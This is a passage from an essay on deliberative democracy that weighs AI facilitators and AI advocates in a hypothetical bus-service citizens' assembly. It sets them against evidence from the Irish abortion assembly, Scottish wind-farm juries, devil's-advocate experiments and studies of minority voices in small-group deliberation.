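An AI facilitator can follow neutral rules even if it cannot be neutral about everything, and outsiders can check whether it does. An auditor could take the record of the bus table, delete the smartphone objection and run the summary again. If the summary stays the same, the objection had no effect on it. Nobody can rerun a human facilitator's session this way. In a similar test, the 2024 researchers had 245 people in 50 groups rank revised statements. The participants did not know that the machine had seen their critiques for only some of the statements, and the groups preferred the ones that drew on the critiques.

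An auditor could also compare the reward model's predicted rankings with members' actual rankings to see whether the errors fall mostly on people who write less fluently. Weinberg wants independent tests to show that AI summaries protect rare and dissenting contributions about as well as human summaries do, and would bar any tool that fails from public use. No established international standard for such a test exists yet. In 2024 the Habermas Machine matched amateur mediators at including the minority view, but that is a low standard.

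McBride raised a fair objection to relying on audits. Members can watch human staff sort their ideas on a whiteboard, but they cannot watch a language model do it. An expert's report months later is little use to someone whose point has just been left out. Showing members each summary of their views before the discussion moves on partly addresses this, because the woman who raised the smartphone problem is the best judge of whether the summary still includes it.

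Neutral rules also give her grounds for complaint. If a facilitator reduces her objection to one word, she can say that isn't what she said, and the seven members who disagree with her about minibuses can see that she is right. She couldn't complain in the same way about an advocate for the minibuses, whose job is to stress one side. The rules don't help the teenager, who said nothing the facilitator could misreport.

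## What human advocates do in deliberative forums

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often let witnesses argue for a contested position but keep them out of the decision. For example, if a seventeen-year-old who wants a late bus has no seat in the county's assembly, the organiser could invite a youth group to make her case.

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of residents studies a ballot measure and reports to voters before the election. The review calls its witnesses "advocates". *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 review of a county's proposal to ban some genetically engineered plants. Twenty residents heard from three advocates for the measure, all official campaigners, and two against it.

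### The Irish assembly on abortion

The Irish assembly that considered abortion barred people from advocacy groups from becoming members and let them take part only as speakers, according to *The Irish Citizens' Assembly 2016*, a summary by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The assembly had 99 members and a chair, Mary Laffoy, a former Supreme Court judge. It considered the Eighth Amendment, a clause protecting the right to life of the unborn. Voters had added the clause to the constitution in 1983, and campaigners had fought over it ever since.

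Laffoy later told a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, how she had chosen the speakers. She took advice from the assembly's staff and a group of experts, and asked members at every weekend what they wanted to hear about. Suiter, who helped survey the members after each weekend, describes a larger role for them in *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process*, writing that a sub-committee of members decided jointly with the expert group who would give evidence. None of these advisers had taken a public position on the amendment.

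Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, the members heard 25 experts, 17 advocacy and representative groups, and six women affected by the amendment. The experts spoke first and explained the law, fatal foetal abnormality, rape and practice abroad. Laffoy had picked them for their impartiality as well as their knowledge, except on ethics, where members heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then the pro-life and pro-choice cases.

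The members heard the six women's testimony on the Saturday afternoon of the fourth weekend. It was played as recorded interviews, so the members could not question the women directly. Most of the women had written to the assembly themselves, and the staff asked a representative group to help find someone in one further situation.

The advocates spoke on the Sunday. Laffoy extended the day's programme but still had to turn some groups away. She chose groups by how far their written submissions dealt with the amendment, whether the submissions contained anything new, and whether the two sides would balance. Each chosen group wrote a five-page paper, gave a presentation and answered questions. Opposing groups shared sessions, and the Citizens' Assembly lists Doctors for Life immediately before Doctors for Choice.

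The Assembly followed the rule of equal time for each side only on that Sunday. Laffoy reminded the members of this at their last meeting and said that starting with facts had improved the information they received (Citizens' Assembly, *Transcript of Final Weekend*, 2023).

Not everyone accepted that the facts had been neutral. One group, Family & Life, used its presentation to criticise the assembly for inviting two earlier speakers. One worked for the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, and the other for the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which provides abortions. Before the questions began, Laffoy replied that both had come in a personal professional capacity, and that members had asked for the information. Whoever was right, the exchange shows that advocates can do more than state their own case. They have a motive to check evidence presented as neutral, and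 they know the field well enough to do it.

In the final votes, 87 per cent of members rejected keeping the clause in full, and 64 per cent said that abortion without restriction should be lawful, with time limits that members voted on separately. In the May 2018 referendum, about 66 per cent of voters supported changing the constitution. It is unknown how much the advocates affected these results. They spoke near the end of the process, and there was no second assembly without them for comparison.

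### Witnesses in three Scottish juries

Roberts and colleagues give a closer view of the witnesses in their study of three citizens' juries, small assemblies that discussed which principles should guide decisions about wind farms in Scotland. The juries had 47 members in total and met in three towns over two Saturdays each in the winter of 2013–14. They were a research project and had no part in any official decision.

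Each jury heard five witnesses on the first Saturday. One was supposed to be neutral, two supported wind farms and two opposed them. Each gave a talk of 10 to 15 minutes, and each session ended with about 20 minutes of questions. The witnesses later answered leftover questions by email but did not attend on the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated.

A board that oversaw the project drew up the list of possible witnesses, and the organisers had to approach 25 people to get seven. One of the seven sat on the board, because the organisers could find nobody else. Two-thirds of the candidates said they were too busy, and half of those mentioned family or caring duties. The work was unpaid apart from expenses. The panels were balanced on little except views about wind farms, and every witness was a man because none of the several women invited could come.

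The nine other forums that Roberts and colleagues examined had similar problems. A Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people to recruit seven, and the Oregon organisers found neutral witnesses especially hard to identify. People with strong views probably have more reason to give up their time. Roberts and colleagues would like jurors to have some say in who appears, partly because whoever picks the witnesses can steer the result.

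The organisers tried to separate informing from advocating. They asked the neutral witness to explain the wider context "rather as a teacher might", and the other four to offer evidence, stories and arguments from their own standpoint. But in interviews afterwards, at least three of the seven witnesses described their job as educating the jurors. Four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available. One complained of having to "dumb down" the material.

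This confusion matters because students expect a teacher to tell them where a theory is weak, but the jurors could not expect that from a wind-energy lobbyist. A lobbyist who believes he is teaching may not notice the difference. Jurors also questioned the neutrality of the neutral speaker, though they found him helpful. The open advocates had opponents in the room, but another witness objected that with the neutral speaker "there's nobody to cross-examine him".

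The witnesses found the job hard. By question time, the jurors knew more than the general public but less than specialists, and several witnesses struggled to pitch their answers at the right level. Some had not expected such an adversarial session. They worried that charisma would sway the jury, and one thought it unfair to put voluntary groups up against industry speakers with "slick presentations". The witnesses each considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' evidence poor, and they complained that nobody faced consequences for giving bad evidence. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, but none of the witnesses sent them. Most witnesses said they would probably not take part again, whereas 97 per cent of the jurors said they would.

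The jurors handled the evidence better than the witnesses expected. Most of their questions were attempts to establish facts, and in their own discussions they returned to what the witnesses had said and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. Transcripts of the second Saturday show jurors testing economic claims against what they knew of their own towns, asking, for example, what wind farms might do to tourism. On health and the environment, they were more inclined simply to wish for clear, unbiased facts.

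One likely reason is that the witnesses never properly debated those subjects. The opponents of wind farms described harm to health and wildlife, and the supporters offered no evidence on these local effects. Having an advocate on each side does not produce a debate on a point that only one of them addresses. In the bus assembly, a charity might describe how badly the booking app works for blind people while the bus company talks only about costs. Members would then hear the complaint but not learn whether the company had an answer.

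### Partisans as members

An organiser could avoid searching for witnesses by making the partisans the members. In *Turning up the heat*, Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007) used German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as the main stakeholders in a dispute, with forums of lay citizens. Germany's 2001 citizens' conference on genetic testing was a forum of lay citizens. According to University Medical Center Göttingen's *First Nation-Wide Citizen Consensus Conference on Genetic Testing*, 19 people discussed the technology with scientists and spent several weeks drafting a joint assessment.

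Hendriks and colleagues found that lay forums did well in deliberative capacity, roughly the ability to support good deliberation, but could fall short in gaining acceptance from outsiders and affecting policy. Partisan forums could also have serious problems with legitimacy and impact, which Hendriks and colleagues had not expected. These forums ought to be stronger on both counts, since their participants bring organisations and influence with them.

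This weakens the case for giving partisans seats. The county might lose some of the open-mindedness of a lottery-selected group without getting anyone outside to accept the result. But leaving partisans out altogether is also risky, because the bus company and the disability charity will still be involved when the council has to act on the recommendations. Hendriks and colleagues treat partisanship as an inevitable part of politics and look for ways to accommodate it without losing the benefits of lay forums. One way is the Irish design, which let campaigners address the members but not vote with them.

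### Different views are not always opposing views

The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued that a varied group, such as one chosen by lottery, will not necessarily raise opposing arguments, so there is still reason to invite people to disagree. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), he imagines an assembly whose members differ in education, class and beliefs but share a fear of some danger. Someone proposes giving the police more powers. Each member can think of a reason in favour from his or her own experience, so their variety only lengthens the list of reasons for the measure, and its drawbacks hardly come up.

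*Deliberación*, the Spanish translation of an earlier paper by Manin (2014), explains why members might not look for drawbacks. Searching takes effort, and people tend to stop once they have one good argument. Someone who notices a problem may keep quiet for fear of looking like an opponent of public safety. Others may not want to obstruct a measure that serves a goal they share.

Even a group that disagrees can miss the drawbacks of the proposals before it. Manin gives the example of a country with high unemployment, where some people propose training schemes and others propose public-sector jobs. A listener could hear an excellent case for each without learning what is wrong with either. At the bus table, one member might praise the minibuses and another might want to spend the money on cheaper fares, without either of them saying what happens to a passenger who has no smartphone.

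Manin also doubts that people give opposing arguments a fair hearing when they do come up. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same material, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. In a later experiment, making the contrary information more prominent corrected this bias better than telling people to be fair. If that holds in an assembly, a facilitator who asks everyone to keep an open mind may reduce the bias less than a speaker who argues the other side's case forcefully.

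Manin wants someone to organise the opposition deliberately. When the ancient Athenians considered replacing a law, they elected five citizens to defend the existing one. Manin would let modern speakers argue for their own interests, as long as they declare them and the interests concern the policy itself rather than, say, the speaker's career. Whether an assigned critic is as useful as a sincere one is a separate question.

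His police example is a thought experiment, and the evidence from actual forums is harder to interpret. Most Deliberative Polls did not produce polarisation, which seemed to weaken the case for advocates. But Manin points out that an early British poll on crime, which showed no systematic shift to extremes, used balanced briefing papers and panels of speakers. If that balance prevented polarisation, the polls support the use of opposing speakers. Manin acknowledges that nobody had measured the effect of each part of the design separately. He also cites an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their minds more while taking in information than while discussing it, though this doesn't show that opposing speakers made the difference.

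### Arguing and judging as separate jobs

An obvious objection to advocates is that they don't deliberate. The political theorist Simone Chambers, quoted in the online reference work Politika, describes deliberation as discussion in which participants are willing to revise their preferences. Nobody expected the Pro Life Campaign or Amnesty International to change their positions when they spoke in Dublin. If members imitated them, the small-table discussions could become a series of prepared speeches.

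Manin proposes that speakers argue and assembly members judge, so only the members have to be willing to change their minds. In Athens, speakers tried to persuade the assembly rather than each other, and the citizens who had listened then decided. In *Book Review*, a review of Manin's collected papers, Niesen (2025) explains that such debate is meant to help the audience see the drawbacks of a view that had looked obvious.

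I think this answer works, but only for a forum that keeps the two jobs apart and still lets its members talk. Niesen points out that Manin's model doesn't strictly require the audience to discuss anything, since each listener can weigh the arguments alone and vote. That would not be enough for an assembly, which has to write its recommendations together. But in *Deliberación*, Manin presents debate as a prelude to discussion, not a replacement for it, and the Irish and Scottish organisers followed that order.

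Someone also has to choose the sides in a debate. All the Scottish witnesses disliked the pro-and-con format, most of them because the issue had more than two sides. Manin concedes that debate simplifies, but counts this as an advantage for citizens who have to choose among complicated policies. His own example, the American fairness doctrine, shows how hard it is to choose the sides. Until 1987 it required broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial issues, and it ended partly because of constant litigation over what counted as an opposing view. The opposite of "replace the buses with minibuses" could be "keep the fixed routes" or "refuse to make the cut", and those positions need different advocates.

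Keeping the jobs apart also depends on who is in the room. Organisers usually exclude witnesses from the deliberation, because members may feel less comfortable talking in front of them. In Ireland even the press had to leave. The AI advocate for non-drivers in the bus example would join the deliberation on the third day, which human advocates are usually excluded from, so its role would go beyond a witness's even if it said the same things.

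An organiser who wanted to preserve the separation could confine the AI to the learning phase, or let members consult it only when they had a question. The Scottish juries did something similar with two organisers, who stayed on the second Saturday as "information officers". They used the jurors' handbook and the witnesses' presentations to answer questions, and sometimes challenged an agreement that had come too easily, but were instructed not to add any evidence of their own. Roberts and colleagues report that the officers were useful, but still warn of the influence they could have had.

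### What an AI would inherit from the human role

Human advocates usually have a stake in the question. All the witnesses in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, which made other witnesses distrust them but also helped the jurors interpret what they said. The interests behind an AI advocate belong to the people who built it and wrote its brief, so Manin's rule about declaring interests would have to apply to those people. Having a stake can also give a speaker knowledge. The six Irish women knew how the amendment had affected their own lives, while an AI could only pass on someone else's account.

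An AI might compare well with human advocates on general expertise. The organisers would not have to ask 25 people to find seven who were free on a Saturday. An AI could explain the cost of a bus route as simply or as technically as each member wanted, which the Scottish witnesses found difficult. It could also help a small charity present its case as smoothly as the bus company does. But it would know about the county's missed connections and unlit bus stops only if someone had included them in its brief.

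Members could cross-examine an AI for much longer than 20 minutes. But the human witnesses answered in front of the whole group, often with an opponent present who could object. The Irish assembly also streamed its proceedings live, as Carnegie UK notes, so people outside could check them. An AI advocate working at five tables might give five different answers to the same question, and no member would hear more than one. To match the human arrangement, the AI would have to answer in front of everyone, or the organiser would have to publish all its answers. Either way, an opponent would need the chance to reply.

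Reputation is a weak safeguard even with human advocates, as the Scottish witnesses' complaint about bad evidence suggests, but it still has some effect. The industry witnesses felt accountable to their investors and stakeholders, and some non-academic witnesses, who thought academics were less accountable, called them "loose cannons". A charity director who misleads the bus assembly does so under her own name, and may have to face the same councillors at the next budget. The AI will not be embarrassed to face them again, so whoever brought it into the assembly has to bear the consequences of its false claims.

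## Devil's advocates compared with sincere dissenters

The campaigners who addressed the Irish assembly believed what they said. An organiser who has no sincere opponent available can ask somebody to play devil's advocate. The term comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the reported miracles frauds. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited a real opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to make the case against her. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully.

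### Why assigned dissent might work

A majority gets much of its power from being unanimous. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a jury's verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90 per cent of the time. A single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free the others to think for themselves. At the bus table, an AI that attacked the minibus plan might make it easier for the woman whose mother has no smartphone to speak up.

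A devil's advocate also adds arguments, which should help a table that has heard too few on one side, whatever the speaker believes.

The role may also make disagreement less awkward. Manin's imaginary citizens feared looking like opponents of public safety, but people can't hold an objection against someone who was assigned to make it. Nemeth thinks the technique appeals to people largely because they want the benefits of dissent without the bad feeling.

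None of these reasons depends on the objector being sincere, so if they were the only reasons, the same objections should work equally well whether or not the speaker meant them.

### The same words, sincere or assigned

Nemeth and her colleagues tested this twice. In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Everyone initially chose less than $150,000, from options that went above $525,000. The messages they read came from a script. Two of the other three people always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award, and participants were told either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it.

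Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate helps people convince themselves they were right. But this finding compares devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, so it doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than having no dissenter.

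Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, asked whether the real opinion of a devil's advocate mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every group. Some groups believed that she sincerely disagreed. Others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Of these, some did not know her own view, some knew that she privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed her objections.

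The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that she believed what she was arguing. In that version, the only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that she had been asked to play the part.

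Nemeth's explanation is that someone playing a role does not show the courage of a person who stands alone against a group, and that others treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change her mind. A more basic reason may be that when someone reads the same material as everyone else and sincerely disagrees, the others have some evidence that they have missed something. A devil's advocate does not provide this evidence, because she was told to disagree and would have done so whatever the material contained.

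The supposedly sincere dissenter in these experiments followed a script, so the experiments measured the effect of believing that a dissenter is sincere. They did not test whether people who really disagree find better objections.

### When the disagreement is real

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied real disagreement in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then formed groups of three in which the members either all favoured the same option or were split. Some groups used a devil's advocate.

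*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes a method for studying what groups choose to read. A group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. It then sees one-sentence summaries of further material, such as experts' assessments, and picks what to read in full. Groups that agree tend to choose material that supports their decision. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because a colleague's honest disagreement makes a group less sure of itself.

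Real disagreement can also bring out facts that only one person knows. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. They divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse than the others to each student alone:

| | All the information | What each student saw |
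|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

Groups of three students could find the best candidate by pooling what they knew. When all three started out favouring the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups found the best one. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 did. When one of them already favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 did. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned more of the information. In one group that agreed, the members announced their preferences and chose without mentioning any information.

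The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong was only just statistically significant, so the finding calls for some caution. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus, who devised this kind of task, found no such benefit. Still, the result suggests that a dissenter can help a group without being right.

Assigned roles had a more limited effect in a similar experiment. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, had 28 groups of three students make four decisions, such as which flat to rent. In half the groups, each student argued for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes at a time, whatever their own preference. These groups mentioned 60 per cent of the available information, against 53 per cent in groups that talked freely. With practice, they also mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew.

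Their decisions were no better. In the three tasks where the best option was hidden, groups of both kinds found it only 7 per cent of the time. Nearly all groups chose what most of their members had wanted beforehand. With 28 groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and its hidden options were especially hard to find. But Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people find information more credible and important when it fits what they already prefer. An AI could make sure everyone at the bus table heard about the valley with no phone signal, and they might still vote as they had intended.

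### Why a devil's advocate can still be worth having

Management researchers have judged devil's advocacy more favourably. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that past research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over relying on experts without any conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes an alternative plan. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, start from earlier findings that both techniques lead to better strategic decisions than seeking consensus. In their own data, groups using either technique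 made better recommendations than their members had made, on average, when working alone.

These findings mostly come from comparing a devil's advocate with no organised opposition, whereas Nemeth mainly compares a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, make both comparisons and find that a devil's advocate reduced the bias towards supportive information, but by less than real disagreement did. A county with no dissenter available could reasonably use a devil's advocate as second best.

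That ranking does not explain why Nemeth's devil's advocates failed to produce any extra solutions. How the groups used the technique may matter. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that a formal procedure for dissent also adds structure to a discussion, which could itself improve decisions. Nemeth's groups had little of this added structure, since they read the same comments in the same format whether or not the dissenter was playing a role.

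The effect of a devil's advocate may also depend on whether everyone has the same information. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that in the usual management study, every member receives the same facts. A devil's advocate may therefore help people make better use of what they already know, without helping them learn from each other. At the bus table, that would help with the reading pack, which everyone has, but less with the smartphone problem, which one member knows about from her mother.

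Assigned and real dissent can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants said individually how they would divide money between two options, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. The tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gives people permission to voice doubts they already have, in which case it would do little for a group with no doubts.

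### Other ways to find an objection

The bus assembly has six members who do not drive and five tables of eight, so the organiser could seat at least one non-driver at every table. This would cost nothing and might provide sincere dissent. But some non-drivers may like the minibuses, and seating them this way could make them feel like representatives of an interest, which DemocracyNext warns against.

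A group can also argue against itself. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff decide on a purchase, then spend several days writing a memo on why it is wrong and answer questions about the memo. She considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. A table that liked the minibuses could write the case against them before voting, and an AI facilitator could help without taking a side.

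Expecting to face objections may have a similar effect. Kerschreiter and colleagues asked 41 groups of like-minded students whether a stage of German education should be a year shorter. Groups that expected to write an essay justifying their answer chose, on average, about 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones. Groups that expected to rebut counterarguments chose roughly equal numbers of each. The same instruction had no effect on 44 groups of naval trainees who discussed whether Germany should have a professional army. Kerschreiter and colleagues traced the difference to confidence. Highly confident groups looked for support whichever task they expected. An organiser should therefore introduce such an exercise early, before members have made up their minds.

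### Disagreements without a right answer

Most of this research used tasks with better and worse answers, such as choosing the best pilot for an airline or making an investment. Some tasks were closer to politics, such as the injury award and the professional army, but for those the researchers measured what people thought about or wanted to read, not whether the decision was fair.

Even if everyone at the bus table accepts that the minibuses would save money and leave some older people at home, they might still disagree about whether the saving is worth it. A devil's advocate could argue that it isn't, but there is no hidden fact for the group to find. A sincere objection might carry more weight. When a member says that her mother would be stuck at home, the others learn who would be affected, and they have to justify their choice to someone who cares about her. It is equally possible that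 people's values hardly change, whoever speaks. Experiments about pilots and flats cannot settle this.

### What sincerity might mean for an AI

An AI devil's advocate has no sincere position in the ordinary sense and argues against the minibuses only because the organiser told it to. It needs no courage to disagree, since it has no friendships with the members to lose. If Nemeth's reasons are right, members should discount its objections at least as much as those of a human role-player.

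This is a hypothesis, because the people in her experiments believed they were dealing with other people. A human devil's advocate may distract others partly because they wonder what the advocate really thinks, and they may not wonder this about a machine. Members might also judge the AI's arguments purely on their merits, or trust them too much because it seems well informed.

An AI that relays other people's objections might do better. Suppose the organiser interviews non-drivers, and the AI tells members that nine of them would have to give up evening classes if they needed an app to book a bus. Members then have evidence of real disagreement, because nine people hold the objection even though the AI does not. They also have people to persuade, and could offer telephone booking and ask the nine whether that would be enough.

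Assigning someone the role of devil's advocate removed the benefit of sincere dissent even when everyone knew that she believed her own arguments. Introducing an AI as the official advocate for non-drivers might have the same effect. An organiser could test this by giving similar tables the same objection from an AI devil's advocate, an AI reporting what non-drivers had said, or a non-driver in person. If the reported objection worked about as well as the non-driver's own, that would suggest that whether real people hold a view matters more than whether a machine delivers it.

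Hiding the AI's role to make it seem sincere would be a bad solution, because it would break Manin's rule about declaring interests.

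## Who may speak for a minority or an absent group

An AI that told the bus assembly about nine non-drivers and their evening classes would be speaking for people outside the room. A charity director does the same, and so does the only non-driver at a table of eight, often without wanting to.

### What a fair lottery gives a small group

Suppose wheelchair users make up 3 per cent of a country's adults, and the country holds a 100-person assembly to discuss public transport. A fair lottery gives them three seats on average. Unless disability is one of the lottery's criteria, there is about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that they get none.

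The members do most of their talking at small tables, where the numbers look worse. The chance that a table of eight includes at least one wheelchair user is

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁸ ≈ 0.22

so nearly four tables in five have none. A group has to make up a little over 8 per cent of the population before a table is more likely than not to include one of its members. Even the bus assembly's six non-drivers, at 15 per cent, would miss about one of the five tables on average if the organiser filled the seats at random.

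Moving the 100 members to random tables for each of six sessions would help, because about three-quarters of those who don't use a wheelchair would sit at least once with someone who does. But each wheelchair user would have to make the same case six times, usually as the only wheelchair user at the table.

Whether three seats are too few depends on whether they are for voting or deliberation. Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that when interests conflict and a body votes, each group should have weight in proportion to its numbers. Deliberation needs someone to speak for each group that has something relevant to add, such as left-handers when the subject is the design of surgical instruments. In theory, one person per group is enough, because the others only need to hear the point.

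Mansbridge argues that, in practice, disadvantaged groups need several representatives. Together, they can develop ideas that go against the prevailing wisdom. They are more willing to voice an unpopular view when other members of their group are present, and they can convince others that the view is widely held. They can also spread out across the committees that work out the details. Most important to Mansbridge, they disagree with each other. One wheelchair user might want ramps on the fixed routes while another would prefer a minibus that comes to the door, and participants who hear from only one of them will get the wrong idea of what wheelchair users want.

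### Having a seat and being heard

A member who has a seat may still say little. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five and varied the number of women at random. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members were about to earn, and chose a rule by secret ballot. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. If everyone had talked equally, each person would have had 20 per cent of the time. The average shares in the mixed groups were:

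| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman did worst under majority rule. Unanimity brought her close to an equal share of the conversation, probably because a group that needs every vote has to listen to everyone. The same rule helped a lone man even more, giving him 29 per cent. The gap under majority rule closed only when four of the five members were women. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected it to close at three, and they suggest this result may be noise.

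Talking time mattered because people who talked more seemed more influential to the rest. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were in the minority, a woman was named most often in 25 per cent of the unanimous groups and 13 per cent of the majority-rule groups. Under majority rule, no woman who was the only one in her group was named most often. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, gives part of the explanation. When women were few under majority rule, they received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

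These groups had no moderator and included only white, non-Hispanic participants, so applying the results to wheelchair users at a facilitated table takes some extrapolation. The study also did not test an 80 per cent threshold like the bus assembly's. For the non-drivers, that threshold works much like majority rule, since the drivers can reach it alone. An organiser might get some of the benefit of unanimity by requiring everyone at a table to approve the summary it sends to the full assembly.

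An AI facilitator could measure each member's talking time during the discussion and invite a quiet member to speak. An AI advocate would give her view more time, but she might speak no more than before, and the others might credit any influence her view had to the AI.

### A discussion of their own

Disadvantaged people can also talk among themselves before joining a discussion with everyone else. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, call this enclave deliberation and tried it in Silicon Valley in 2006, when more than 40 cities were planning a shared wireless network. Each of the 12 panel members belonged to at least one group with little home broadband, such as people on low incomes, disabled people and the elderly. Over three weekends they studied a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts from industry, government and community organisations,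 and agreed on recommendations.

A like-minded panel such as this can polarise and may never hear the best case against its views, and outsiders may dismiss its conclusions as special pleading. Karpowitz and colleagues reply that the separate discussion should be one stage in a larger process, with contact with other views before and after it. They add that a shift towards an extreme is not always a mistake, since most Americans in the early 1800s would have called the abolition of slavery extreme.

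The panel's members reported more disagreement as the weekends went on, and one of their longest arguments concerned free internet access for people on low incomes. An outside advocate would probably have demanded it. Some members opposed it because they thought people would not value a free service and feared it would be worse. Others refused to drop the idea. The panel settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security that full-price customers would get. Members also raised privacy and public oversight, which the organisers had left out of the briefing paper.

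The panel learned more than a control group of 15 people who did not deliberate. But there was no mixed panel for comparison, so the study shows that a separate discussion can go well but can't show whether it works better than a mixed one. Only seven of the experts and advisers answered the survey afterwards, and they mostly supported the recommendations. Broadband policy was also new at the time, and people may find it easier to keep an open mind when nobody has taken sides yet.

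*Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes ways to build such sessions into forums that also include a representative sample of the public. In the bus assembly, the six non-drivers could meet for an afternoon, perhaps with some non-drivers from outside, and bring a page of conclusions to the other 34 members. In it they could state the trade-offs they would accept, which an AI advocate may get wrong. The six might feel singled out, as DemocracyNext warns, but the organiser could reduce that risk by making the session optional.

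### What gives someone the right to speak for others

The usual answer is that people may speak for a group if its members have authorised them and can hold them accountable, by correcting or dismissing them if they do it badly. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, find both requirements in theories of representation from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 classic onwards. Pitkin defined representation as "substantive acting for others". If the county's non-drivers elected a spokesperson and could vote her out, she would meet both requirements. The six non-drivers in the assembly can speak from experience, but they meet neither requirement, because a lottery chose them and no other non-driver can remove them.

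In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin studies people who speak for a group without being formally elected, such as Greta Thunberg. She argues that authorisation still matters, above all because only an authorised spokesperson can make concessions on the group's behalf. Suppose the drivers offer to keep the school bus if the non-drivers give up the Sunday service. An AI advocate could report that most of the non-drivers it interviewed would accept. Without their authorisation, it could not accept for them, and the assembly should not record the exchange as a deal.

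Mansbridge offers shared experience as a different ground for representing a group. This covers more than visible traits such as skin colour, so a former farmer can represent farmers. She thinks this kind of representation helps deliberation most when a group distrusts outsiders or its interests are not yet clear. For example, few non-drivers in the county have a settled opinion about a booking app that does not exist yet, but someone who has lived without a car can recognise a problem with it when the discussion takes an unexpected turn. Mansbridge accepts that right-handers can learn a good deal about left-handers by reading about them, talking to them and living with them, but thinks this is often not enough in these two situations. An AI has at best read a great deal about a group without sharing its experience.

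Choosing representatives for their shared experience can encourage essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group have the same nature and interests. It can also weaken accountability, since voters may trust a representative who resembles them and stop checking what that person does. And a shared label doesn't guarantee shared experience. In an essay excerpted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls a conversation in which unspoken rules required a woman called Helen to defer to him about an experience neither of them had had, because of his race. Similarly, a retired driver who lives next to the railway station is a non-driver but may know very little about waiting for the last bus.

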